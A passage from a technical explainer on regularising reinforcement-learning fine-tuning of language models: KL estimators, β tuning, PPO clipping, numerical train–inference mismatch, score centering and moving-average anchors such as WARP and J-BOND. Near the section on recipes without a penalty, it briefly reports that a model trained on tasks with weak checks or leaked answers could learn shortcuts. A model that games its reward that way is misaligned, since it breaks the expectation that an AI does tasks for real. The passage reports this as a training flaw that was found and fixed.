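k1 and k3 have the right average, and k3 usually varies less from sample to sample, which is why many developers adopted it. But an optimiser follows the slope, and only two combinations get that right: k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss. Liu and colleagues proved that these two have the same expected gradient whenever the responses come from the current policy.

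k1 in the loss has no average effect at all. The anchor's probabilities are constants, so they vanish on differentiation, and what remains is noise with a mean of zero.

k3 in the reward is worse, because in this example its slope has the wrong sign. It charges 2.39 for every "no" and 0.14 for every "yes", so the policy learns to avoid "no", although the anchor gives that answer half the time. k1 does the opposite and pays a bonus of 1.61 for each "no".

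GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, where its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(anchor ‖ policy). This still leads back to the anchor when there is no reward, but with a reward it leads to a different optimum, which Tang and Munos give as β · π₀(y)/(λ − r(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At this optimum, the shortcut that starts at 1 per cent and earns one extra point has a probability of 10 per cent when β = 1, compared with 2.7 per cent under the intended penalty. When β = 0.1, its probability is lower than under the intended penalty, at 90 per cent compared with 99.55. These figures hold for a one-token response. On longer responses, the token-level k3 loss does not follow the gradient of any sequence-level divergence.

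Far from the anchor, k3's gradient can be much too small or much too large. When the policy makes a token 100 times more likely than the anchor does, the correct gradient has a weight of 4.6 on that token and k3's has 0.99. When the token is 100 times less likely, the weights are −4.6 and −99. k3 therefore only weakly penalizes tokens that the policy has made much more likely, and can cause a very large update on a token that the policy has almost stopped producing.

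The gradient error is simple to fix. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open language model, multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the sampling policy, which corrects the gradient. The k3+ estimator in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines k3's value with k2's gradient. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss also works when the data are fresh. For k3, the two slopes in the table, 0.400 and −0.202, add up to the true slope of 0.198.

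### What the estimators did in training

Tang and Munos found the faulty versions in widely used open-source libraries, but the fault did not always matter. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with β = 0.001, k3 in the loss reached about the same reward at each level of divergence as the correct gradient. The policy had stayed close to its anchor, where the two directions of KL nearly coincide. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two began far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress. A long run of reinforcement learning can also leave the policy far from its anchor, although neither experiment was such a run.

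Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with fresh data at every step and β = 0.5. Runs with k1 in the loss were nearly identical to runs without a penalty. Putting k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the anchor than k3 did, and made rewards and response lengths steadier.

Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β, as expected from the wrong sign in the table. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at some settings, and for Qwen it collapsed at all of them when each batch was used for four updates. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored 64.0 per cent on mathematics problems, compared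 with 61.3 per cent for k3 in the loss. On college physics questions, which were not part of the training, the scores were 50.8 and 42.9 per cent respectively.

That comparison keeps β equal but not the distance from the anchor. Lower values of β raised scores for both combinations, so part of k3's deficit may reflect a stronger penalty. The reversed direction can also score higher than the usual one. Zhang and Ba computed both directions accurately, with a moving average of the model as the anchor, and the reversed direction averaged 42.3 per cent on their search questions, compared with 36.4 per cent for the usual one. Adding a term that encourages variety raised the usual direction's average to 42.5 per cent.

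If the code applies k3 to whole responses, the exponential in w becomes a serious problem, because a response 20 nats less likely under the policy than under the anchor gives a w of about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports choosing k2 for this reason, based on an experiment on Sudoku puzzles.

### Choosing β

A value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, because the optimum depends on the two only through r/β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to give scores with mean 0 and variance 1 on the initial model's output, then used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In the InstructGPT experiments, human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes a small fixed β as current practice, except in the many reasoning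 recipes that drop the penalty.

The same β can still produce different amounts of drift. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs differing only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore fixed the divergence and let a feedback controller adjust β:

e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 ),

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the measured divergence is 13 and β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.3, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises to 0.1 · 1.02 = 0.102. With a divergence of 9 nats, β would instead fall to 0.099. Each update changes β by at most 2 per cent, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

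*Pixelis* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, uses a controller that also responds to the accumulated error and to the latest change in the error. The authors report that it settles faster and overshoots less. Their target is 0.15 nats per token, which would allow 150 nats over a 1,000-token response. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats covered a whole 24-token continuation, or about 0.42 nats per token, so anyone borrowing a target needs to check whether it is per token or per response.

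### Why learning stalls

For a choice between two outcomes, the balance between reward and penalty is easy to calculate. Let v be the log-odds of the better outcome, p its probability and v₀ its log-odds under the anchor. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives the slope of the KL as p(1 − p) · (v − v₀). If the better outcome earns d points more, the slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p) · d. The slope of the whole objective is then

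p(1 − p) · ( d − β · (v − v₀) ).

The reward contributes a constant d to the bracket, while the penalty grows with distance from the anchor. The bracket reaches zero at the fixed anchor's optimum, v − v₀ = d/β, but progress slows well before that. With β = 0.1 and d = 1, the penalty cancels half of the reward's push by the time an outcome that starts at 1 per cent reaches 60 per cent. An improvement worth only 0.1 points stops after its odds have risen 2.7-fold. A model can therefore make large improvements and then stall on small ones that it could still learn.

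*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA on prolonged training, reports that the KL term increasingly dominates the loss and the policy updates shrink. In the logs, the raw reward and the divergence from the anchor both level off. If a controller adjusts β, the divergence stays near its target and β climbs.

The reward can even fall. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run with an adaptive β that started at 0.05 lost reward partway through, which the paper attributes to the penalty coming to outweigh the reward. Without the penalty, the same method reached a higher reward but a much larger divergence. Monitoring such a run requires separate curves for the raw reward, the divergence and β, because the reward minus the penalty can flatten or fall while the raw reward is still rising.

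A model that has learned all it can from its prompts also produces flat curves. To tell the two causes apart, a developer can restart from a recent snapshot with a lower β. If the reward begins to climb again, the anchor was holding it back. Another remedy is to reset the anchor, which Ackermann and colleagues found worked better than reducing β in stages.

The factor p(1 − p) can stop learning in another way. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* considers a model that may decline to answer and loses points for errors. If it answers nearly everything at first and its answers lose points on average, training drives the probability of answering towards zero. The factor then approaches zero too, and so does the anchor's pull. Suppose the log-odds of answering start at 4. When they have fallen to −10, the pull back is about 1,600 times weaker than when they were at 0, even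 though the policy is much further from its anchor. A penalty towards the initial model therefore protects poorly against losing a behaviour completely, and the divergence curve will be flat in this case too.

### What the extra copy costs

The anchor needs memory for its weights but not for gradients or optimiser statistics, because it isn't trained. At two bytes per weight, a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes. Training the policy typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes, so the anchor adds roughly an eighth. If training changes only a small add-on to frozen weights, switching the add-on off recovers the initial model, so no second copy is needed.

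The anchor has to process each sampled response once, which takes about a third as much computation as one training pass because there is no backward step. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch. At that rate, the anchor adds about 8 per cent to the training computation, not counting the computation needed to generate the responses.

Computing the divergence exactly takes far more memory, because it requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, under both models. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a response of 10,000 tokens, these probabilities take up 3 gigabytes per model. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) shows that summing over all possible next tokens at each position, instead of using only the sampled one, gives a less noisy estimate of both the divergence and its gradient. As a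 compromise, Zhang and Ba sum exactly over the 32 most probable tokens and sample one of the rest, which reduces the 3 gigabytes to less than a megabyte.

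## Limiting each update relative to the sampling policy

A limit centred on the sampling policy needs no extra copy of the model, because the generating system can record each token's probability as it samples. After the first round, the limit is no longer centred on the initial model.

### The importance ratio and the clip

A batch of responses shows how the sampling policy performs, but the optimiser needs to estimate how the current policy would perform. The importance ratio makes the conversion. With μ for the sampling policy and π for the current one, the ratio for a sampled token y is

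ratio = π(y) / μ(y).

If the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 1 per cent and the current policy gives it 2 per cent, the ratio is 2, and each occurrence in the batch counts twice. Because estimates become unreliable when ratios stray far from 1, PPO maximises the average, over all sampled tokens, of

min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where A is the token's advantage and "clip" replaces a number outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A common value of ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

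If a token has an advantage of +1.7 and a probability of 1 per cent under the sampling policy, raising its probability to 1.1 per cent increases the expression from 1.7 to 1.87. The expression reaches 2.04 at 1.2 per cent and is still there at 3 per cent. Its slope is zero beyond 1.2 per cent, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. With a negative advantage, the slope is zero below a ratio of 0.8 instead.

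| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |

The minimum in the formula produces the asymmetry. If updates on other tokens have moved this token's probability in the wrong direction, the token still contributes a gradient that can move the probability back.

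The clip removes the incentive to move a ratio further outside the range, but it does not keep ratios inside it. One large step can take a token's ratio from 1 to 1.5, and the clipped objective is flat there, so it does not pull the ratio back as a KL penalty towards the sampling policy would. A clipped token's ratio can also keep changing, since updates on other tokens change the same weights. If the system makes only one update from each fresh batch, every ratio equals 1 when the optimiser computes the gradient, so the clip does nothing and the learning rate alone controls the size of the change.

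### A speed without a final distance

Each round starts from a new sampling policy, so all the ratios return to 1. With ε at 0.2, a token that starts at 1 per cent can reach 1.2 per cent in the first round and 1.44 per cent in the second. It can reach 6.2 per cent after ten rounds and pass 50 per cent in the 22nd, with every update within the limit. If we treat the choice as this token against all others, no round moves the policy by more than 0.017 nats, but after 22 rounds it is 1.86 nats from where it began.

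A smaller ε only delays this. At ε = 0.1, the same rise takes about 41 rounds. At ε = 0.2, a token that starts at one in a million needs 72 rounds to reach the same final probability, so a run lasting hundreds of rounds can make even very rare behaviour common. The clip limits how fast the policy changes, but how far it finally moves depends on the reward and the length of training.

### Separating the source of the data from the centre of the limit

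PPO uses the sampling policy for two purposes: to correct for where the data came from, and to mark the centre of the permitted range. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, separated them. The correction has to use the policy that generated the data, or the estimate is biased. The range can be centred on any recent policy, which they call the proximal policy. Their clipped objective is

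( π_prox(y) / μ(y) ) · min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where the ratio is now π(y)/π_prox(y). If the proximal policy is the sampling policy, the factor in front equals 1 and this is ordinary PPO.

They tested the idea on 16 video games from the Procgen benchmark, making the data artificially old by holding each batch in a buffer for a fixed number of rounds (65,536 game steps each) before the optimiser used it. When PPO treated the most recent policy as if it had generated the data, even a short delay made training highly unstable. When PPO used the true sampling policy for both purposes, training was steadier, but short delays slowed learning unnecessarily because the range was centred on an outdated policy. With the two separated, performance hardly fell until the data were about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 game steps. For very old data, centring the range on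 the sampling policy helped by restraining the updates further.

Hilton and colleagues kept the centre at a chosen age by using a moving average of the weights, which avoids the large amount of memory needed to store a copy of the network from every recent step. They called the result PPO-EWMA. By default, the average was about eight gradient steps old. They tuned this setting on eight of the games, and PPO-EWMA beat PPO by a small margin on each of the other eight. The same change also improved a related algorithm, PPG, on all eight of those games. It added 30 per cent to PPO's computation and 2.3 per cent to PPG's, not counting the computation needed to run the games.

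The separation also explains why shrinking the batch loosens the limit on updates. If a developer cuts each round to a quarter of its length, the centre moves four times as often for the same amount of data. At ε = 0.2, a token's probability can then rise by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, instead of 1.2. Hilton and colleagues compensated by making the average older as the batches shrank, and they also adjusted the optimiser's step size and the scaling of the advantages. Going from 256 parallel copies of each game to one changed PPG's final normalised score by only 0.052. The step size mattered most, and the age of the average mattered a little at every batch size.

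They concluded that the important thing is to control how fast the policy changes, and that any recent policy can serve as the centre. This conflicts with the original argument for trust regions, in which estimates become unreliable because the policy has moved too far from the sampling policy. Their evidence comes from small networks playing games, so the conclusion may not carry over to language models, where a response can contain thousands of tokens whose ratios multiply. Their practical advice carries over more easily. If far fewer than 1 per cent of ratios are being clipped, a larger batch per round or an older centre will probably help. If far more than 10 per cent are being clipped with only one pass over the data, the learning rate is often too high.

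### Why agents make the limit harder to keep

An agent acts through a series of tool calls, so one attempt can be very long. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete command-line tasks, allowing up to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls per attempt. According to Lambert, a co-author, instability in that project increased beyond ten model turns and was absent below five.

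Attempts at coding tasks can also take anywhere from minutes to days, so developers let the generating machines keep running while training proceeds. By the time a long response is finished, the training system may have updated the weights many times, and different parts of the response may come from different versions of the model.

Even with identical weights, the generating and training systems can assign different probabilities to the same token. They run different programs, which add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In a four-bit number format, for example, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 while 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Models built from many specialised subnetworks, or "experts", are especially prone to this mismatch because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable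 On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, point out that this creates a gap between the policies even when the training schedule uses only fresh data, and that the gap compounds over many turns.

If the two systems' log-probabilities for each token differ by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the errors over 10,000 tokens add up to a standard deviation of 1. The ratio for the whole response is then typically wrong by a factor of up to 2.7 in either direction. Most recipes avoid this compounding by applying a separate ratio to each token. However, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a token's ratio corrects the choice of that token but not the chance of having reached that point in the response.

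The same paper splits the ratio into two factors, one for the change from training and one for the disagreement between the systems. Suppose the generating system recorded a probability of 1.0 per cent for a token, the training system computes 1.3 per cent from the same weights, and updates then raise it to 1.4 per cent. The full ratio is 1.4, but training accounts for a factor of only 1.08. With a positive advantage, a clip of 0.2 on the full ratio would exclude the token from the update even though training had barely changed its probability.

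This can waste much of a batch. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a run on the model GLM-5.2, reported by the company Fireworks, in which clipping discarded about 45 per cent of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20, although the divergence between the two systems was only about 0.013. When the engineers made them agree exactly, no tokens were clipped and training remained stable.

### Limiting the change in probability

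A ratio is a poor guide to how much a policy has changed, because doubling a tiny probability hardly affects the model's output. DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), which Qi and colleagues introduced alongside their trust-region bound for long responses, replaces the ratio test with one based on total variation. This measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A version that takes less compute groups all tokens except the sampled one together, so the total variation is |π(y) − μ(y)|. If it exceeds a threshold, DPPO can mask the token, leaving it out of the update.

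Ivison and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1. The two rules can give opposite verdicts:

| Probability when sampled | Current probability | Ratio | Within a clip of 0.2? | Change in probability | Within DPPO's threshold of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 2.0 | No | 0.00001 | Yes |
| 99% | 80% | 0.81 | Yes | 0.19 | No |

The first row could easily be a rounding difference between the two systems. The second row is a large change in behaviour, since the model now does something else 20% of the time instead of 1%.

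Like clipping, DPPO limits how far the policy can move in each round but not in total, and its limit is looser for rare tokens. A token at 1 per cent can gain ten percentage points per round, so it can pass 50 per cent in five rounds, compared with 22 under clipping. A token at one in a million could also pass 50 per cent in five rounds, compared with 72 under clipping, though in practice it would rarely appear in a batch and so would take much longer to start rising. Replacing clipping with DPPO to prevent collapse therefore won't necessarily keep the model closer to its initial behaviour.

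In early trials, Ivison and colleagues found DPPO more stable than GRPO. They also kept the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduced the mismatch between the two systems.

### Small differences that always point the same way

Any threshold lets smaller differences through. Marek and Ryabinin showed in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) that such differences can ruin a run if they are systematic.

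When both answers to a yes-or-no question earn a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, but rounding errors can still change the policy. For example, the training system may give "yes" a probability of 50 per cent while the generating system, because of rounding, gives it 51 per cent. "Yes" then appears slightly too often in the batch. The average gradient with respect to the log-odds of "yes" is 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.01, which moves the trained policy towards the sampling policy. If rounding makes the generating system's probability one percentage point higher again each time it receives new weights, "yes" becomes steadily more common.

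If the sampling policy were fixed, the trained policy would come to match it and then stop changing. Problems arise because the sampling policy is a copy of the model and changes as the model trains. Marek and Ryabinin use this to explain why a model can learn safely from text written by an entirely different model, while reinforcement learning can collapse because of tiny numerical differences between two copies of the same model.

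GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. The advantages sum to zero over the whole group, but not at each point within a response. The expected advantage is positive after a promising opening, where the bias pulls the policy towards the sampling policy, and negative after a mistake, where the bias pushes the policy away from it.

Their remedy, score centering, subtracts the average gradient that the sampling policy would produce at each position. In the example, this subtracts 0.01 from each sample's contribution, which makes the average zero. If one answer had earned more than the other, the model would still learn from that difference. Calculating the average exactly requires the sampling policy's probabilities for all 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each position, which would take up about 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens.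 Recording only the 128 most probable tokens at each position worked equally well in their tests, and run times were within 1 per cent of those for other methods.

In their first experiments, they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and added a fixed random offset to the weights of the sampling copy. At three increasing levels of noise, DPPO collapsed at about steps 160, 80 and 20. Truncated importance sampling, which caps large ratios, remained stable at the lowest level but collapsed at about steps 180 and 40 at the other two. Only runs with score centering, alone or combined with importance sampling, remained stable at the highest level. A bias too small to reach DPPO's threshold affects every update. These results are therefore consistent with DPPO's success in the command-line project, where engineers had deliberately reduced that bias.

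Marek and Ryabinin then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics while reducing the numerical precision of the generating system. With eight-bit numbers, training was stable without any correction and reached 58 per cent accuracy on the training problems. When they also stored the model's working memory of earlier tokens in four-bit floating point, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52 per cent and truncated importance sampling reached 51. In the harshest setting, with integer formats, score centering reached 30 per cent, truncated importance sampling reached 12, and every other method scored less than 5.

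When the sampling copy received new weights only every 64 steps, so that the data was old, score centering worked best in combination with importance sampling. PPO's clipping did not fail in this test, but it did with reduced precision and with added noise. That fits its design, since the clip responds to changes made by training and not to numerical errors.

The researchers deliberately made all these settings severe and used short responses as a stand-in for long runs with milder differences, which they lacked the resources to repeat enough times. Runs collapsed earlier at higher noise levels, which supports the idea that the bias accumulates but does not show how many steps an ordinary run would last. Score centering also sets no limit on how far a real reward can move the policy. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) adds a KL penalty towards the sampling policy at each token.

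### Making the two systems agree

Marek and Ryabinin considered it impractical to eliminate the numerical differences, because generation would become much slower. Two months later, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* that generation slowed by only 8.7 per cent when they made both systems compute exactly the same probability for every token sampled from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model.

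REINFORCE Zero is a method from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact for training on data from older weights. Ordinary importance sampling can correct for the age of the weights, which changes the importance ratios smoothly, but it does not remove numerical disagreement, which fluctuates. REINFORCE Zero eliminates this disagreement and then uses the ratios without clipping them or rejecting samples.

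Training remained stable for 20,000 updates. The data came from weights two or eight updates old on mathematics and 64 updates old on tasks with tools. Training steps ran at 2.40 times the rate of a synchronous system that had the same exact agreement but alternated between generation and training.

These results challenge the usual explanation for clipping. Marek and Ryabinin, like many others, regard training with unrestricted ratios as unstable because rare tokens can have extremely large ratios. If numerical disagreement is the main cause of those ratios, a developer can fix the disagreement and train without clipping. But then only the learning rate and the rewards determine how fast the policy changes, so a run can remain stable for 20,000 updates and still finish far from the initial model.

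### Recipes without a penalty towards the initial model

*GLM-5* adapted a method called IcePop, removing its KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". For reasoning tasks, it discarded a token if the training and generating systems disagreed about its probability by more than a factor of 2. It separately clipped the ratio between the token's probabilities after and before training updates to between 0.8 and 1.28. At the upper limit, a token's probability could rise from 1 to 50 per cent in 16 rounds. However, the paper describes this stage as entirely on-policy, and with one update per fresh batch the clip would have had no effect.

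For agent tasks, the weights could change several times within one response, and storing every old version to compute exact ratios was not feasible. The developers therefore used the probabilities recorded during generation and a single ratio for both sources of change. Tokens outside the permitted range in either direction contributed nothing to the update. The team also discarded any response whose oldest part came from weights too many versions behind. The component that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to gave slightly different results from run to run, and training deteriorated sharply within a few steps until the team replaced it with a repeatable version. To recover earlier skills, the team used a final stage in which the model generated its own responses and learned to match the probabilities that teacher models from earlier stages gave to each token.

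Accounts of how Moonshot AI trained its Kimi models differ. Lambert describes the recipes from K2 to K3 as using no KL penalty or reference policy, and as masking tokens whose log-ratio to the sampling policy falls outside a set interval. Xu and colleagues connect K1.5 and K2 with a method that penalises departure from the previous round's policy. The two accounts may differ partly in terminology, because some writers use "KL penalty" only for a penalty on departure from a fixed model. A penalty centred on the previous round would slow each update without holding the model near its starting point, so under either description K2 had no lasting tie to the initial model.

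Ivison and colleagues also set β to zero, after a direct comparison. According to Lambert, a small penalty for moving away from the initial model made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team chose the higher reward. That choice was less risky because they tested a snapshot every 100 steps and kept the one with the best score on a set of command-line tasks, so they could still use an earlier snapshot if a run collapsed late. A developer who needs the final weights, perhaps to begin another stage of training, would have more reason to use the penalty despite the lower reward.

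Many of the collapses had causes that an anchor would not have fixed. Runs often failed after 300 steps. Sampling more responses per task helped, and with more reliable software for running the tasks, a run that would have collapsed at step 300 could train smoothly to step 1,000. The 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 20.5 to 29.6 per cent. Its score on competition mathematics, with access to the same tools, rose from 72 to 93 per cent, so training without the penalty had not damaged that skill.

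Without a penalty towards the initial model, the quality of the scorer matters more. The team had a language model inspect their original 14,601 tasks, and it judged that 76 per cent had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution. In another 11 per cent, the answer was already in the files given to the agent. After the team repaired or removed the faulty tasks, the trained model's score on the easier Terminal-Bench Lite rose from 59.8 to 65.6 per cent. The team attributes the gain to fewer opportunities to learn shortcuts. A limit on each update would only have slowed the learning of those shortcuts.

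## Using a moving average of the model as the anchor

A penalty towards a moving average of the model is a compromise between a fixed penalty towards the initial model, which can stall a long run, and a limit centred on the sampling policy, which resets every round. The average trails the policy by tens to thousands of updates, so the penalty resists fast change without limiting how far the model can eventually move. Hilton and colleagues used a moving average to centre PPO's clipping range. The methods below instead use it as the anchor of a KL penalty, and they usually average over many more updates.

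### The procedure

Training starts with two identical copies of the initial model, the policy and the average. Each step proceeds as it would with a fixed anchor, except that the training code computes the KL penalty against the average. After the update, the code moves the average a fraction 1 − η of the way towards the policy's new weights. Some recipes do this only once every several updates. Zhang and Ba point out that the average needs no extra storage during training, since it replaces the fixed copy.

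Low numerical precision can stop the average from updating. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. With η at 0.99, an averaged weight of 0.02 will not change until the policy's weight differs from it by about 0.006, because the update from any smaller difference rounds to zero. Most weights change far less than that in fine-tuning, so the average stays at the initial model and the developer unknowingly uses a fixed anchor. Storing the average in 32-bit numbers avoids the problem.

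Each time the average moves, the share of old weights in it is multiplied by the fraction η, which gives the average an effective memory of about 1/(1 − η) moves. At η = 0.99, with a move at every step, the memory is about 100 steps and the share of any old snapshot halves about every 69 steps. If the average moves only every ten steps, both figures are ten times as long, at 1,000 and 690 steps. Some papers instead define the rate as the share of new weights, so the same setting would be 0.01.

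When the moving average has a 1,000-step memory, the initial weights make up 90 per cent of it after 100 steps, 37 per cent after 1,000 and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. The penalty therefore ties the model to the initial model at first, and this tie gradually weakens.

### WARP: averaging, merging and stepping back

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of a moving-average anchor on a language model. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as a conversational agent with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes responses more probable in proportion to their reward. The average had a memory of 100 steps, and they included the penalty in the reward, with β set to 0.1.

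They compared this anchor with a fixed one, the initial model, over runs of up to 9,000 steps. With the fixed anchor and the same β, the reward soon levelled off near −0.62 (higher is better, and the zero point is arbitrary). Lowering β to 0.01 raised the plateau to about −0.46. Without any penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but the divergence from the initial model reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run. With the averaged anchor, the reward kept rising past the point where it had levelled off with the fixed anchors. At low divergence, the fixed anchor with β = 0.01 did equally well, so the averaged anchor helped mainly at higher divergence.

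Halving the averaging rate had much the same effect as doubling β. Both slowed training and slightly improved the reward at a given divergence. The lag equation predicts this similarity because the model's long-run speed depends only on the ratio of αβλ to 1 − η, which both changes double.

WARP uses an averaged anchor in the first of its three stages. The second stage merges separate runs that started from the same weights and saw the prompts in different orders. The changes in weights from two runs were nearly at right angles, so a plain average of them is only 71 per cent as long as either one. WARP instead uses spherical interpolation, which preserves the length. The merged model had a higher reward than either run and a slightly higher divergence. Plain averaging mostly lowered the divergence.

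The final stage moves the merged model back towards its starting weights:

result = 0.7 · start + 0.3 · merged model.

The resulting model keeps 30 per cent of the change. Moving back towards the initial model reduced the divergence almost in proportion but reduced the reward by less, so the interpolated models had more reward at a given divergence than models from any point in the original training runs. The gain was much smaller when the researchers interpolated the model from a single run instead of a merged model.

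This stage restores the tie to the initial model that is lost when the anchor is a moving average. But WARP can be repeated, and each iteration starts from the previous result, so the tie weakens again. If five iterations each produced a merged change of the same length in the same direction, the model would end 1.5 times that length from the initial weights. In the experiments, reward and divergence both rose with each iteration. The developer can still choose a point between the initial model and the last one by interpolating their weights.

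Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model was accurate only for text fairly close to the initial model's, so they also compared models side by side, on a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better" and 1 means "better". Against Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, the run with only an averaged anchor scored 0.07. One iteration of all three stages scored 0.13 and three iterations scored 0.18, after which the scores stopped improving. More than half of WARP's advantage over Mixtral thus came from merging, interpolation and repetition. These require a lot of training, since five iterations with two runs each took 66,000 training steps in total.

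### J-BOND: repeatedly learning from the better of two samples

Best-of-N sampling improves a model's output without training. The model generates N responses to a prompt, and a reward model selects the best. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained a policy to produce such responses in a single attempt. Since a large N requires many samples, they used a small N repeatedly. In each round, the policy learns to match the best of two samples from an anchor, and the anchor then moves towards the policy. The better of two best-of-two samples is the best of four, so after M ideal rounds the policy matches the best of 2^M samples from the initial model.

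If ties between responses are negligible, the best-of-N distribution has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N nats from the model that generated the samples. One round of best-of-two moves the model 0.19 nats. Ten successive rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which is 5.9 nats from the initial model, and each later round adds almost log 2, or 0.69 nats. The drift therefore grows almost linearly for as long as training keeps finding better responses.

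J-BOND, the practical version, uses a moving average of the model as the anchor. For each prompt, it samples one response from the policy and two from the average. Half of the update makes the better of the average's two responses more probable. The other half gives the policy's response a reward of −log 16 (about −2.8) if it scored below both of the others and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the log-ratio between the policy and the average. A response of median quality scores below both others a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −log 2, the logarithm of its 50 per cent rank. The average therefore both restrains the policy and supplies the responses that the policy's own are compared with. This requires extra generation, since two of every three responses come from the average.

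The cleanest comparison with a fixed anchor used a small model that summarised news articles. With a fixed anchor and N of 4, 8 or 16, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller N. When the researchers instead replaced the anchor with the current policy every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising. The moving anchor let the policy move further from the initial model, but at a given divergence from that model, both kinds of anchor gave essentially the same quality.

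Sessa and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Gemma to compare a moving-average anchor, which moved 2 per cent of the way towards the policy's current weights at each step, with an anchor copied from the policy every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the policy trained with the moving average stayed significantly closer to the initial model. They credit the average with reducing variance. This is plausible, because averaging cancels much of the noise that a snapshot picks up from the latest updates.

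J-BOND also earned more reward at a given divergence than REINFORCE with a fixed anchor, at all four values of β from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND's divergence from the initial model rose linearly throughout, as the ideal calculation predicts. The two methods differ in more than the anchor, so this comparison does not isolate the anchor's effect. Google used J-BOND for Gemma 1.1, which scored 0.08 against Mixtral in the WARP comparison, about the same as the run with only an averaged anchor.

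### EMA-PG: separating the anchor from the estimator

Zhang and Ba combine an averaged anchor with a new way of computing the penalty, and call the combination EMA-PG. They start from GRPO, set β to 0.001, update all the model's weights and use an average with a memory of 1,000 steps.

For the search tasks, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions using a search engine and tested it on seven sets of questions. Before training, it averaged 5.9 per cent.

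| Recipe | Anchor | How it computes the penalty | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARP-style | Moving average | Over whole responses | 10.6% |
| GRPO | Initial model | k3 on sampled tokens | 31.2% |
| GRPO with averaged anchor | Moving average | k3 on sampled tokens | 34.8% |
| EMA-PG, usual KL direction | Moving average | Sum over the 32 most probable tokens, plus a sampled one | 36.4% |
| EMA-PG, usual direction with a term for variety | Moving average | As above | 42.5% |
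| EMA-PG, reversed direction | Moving average | As above | 42.3% |

Replacing the fixed anchor with the average, and changing nothing else, added 3.6 percentage points. The score rose on all seven sets, but the gains varied. It went from 29.7 to 34.5 per cent on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, but only from 27.4 to 27.7 on the similar 2WikiMultiHopQA. The rest of the improvement, to about 42 per cent, came with the new estimator. The run with the reversed direction also used half the learning rate, so that step did not test the estimator alone. The table of scores has no error ranges, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

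Zhang and Ba also varied η with the new estimator. An η of 0.99 worked best for both directions of the KL and performed better than a fixed anchor, so the benefit of averaging does not seem to depend on k3's faulty gradient.

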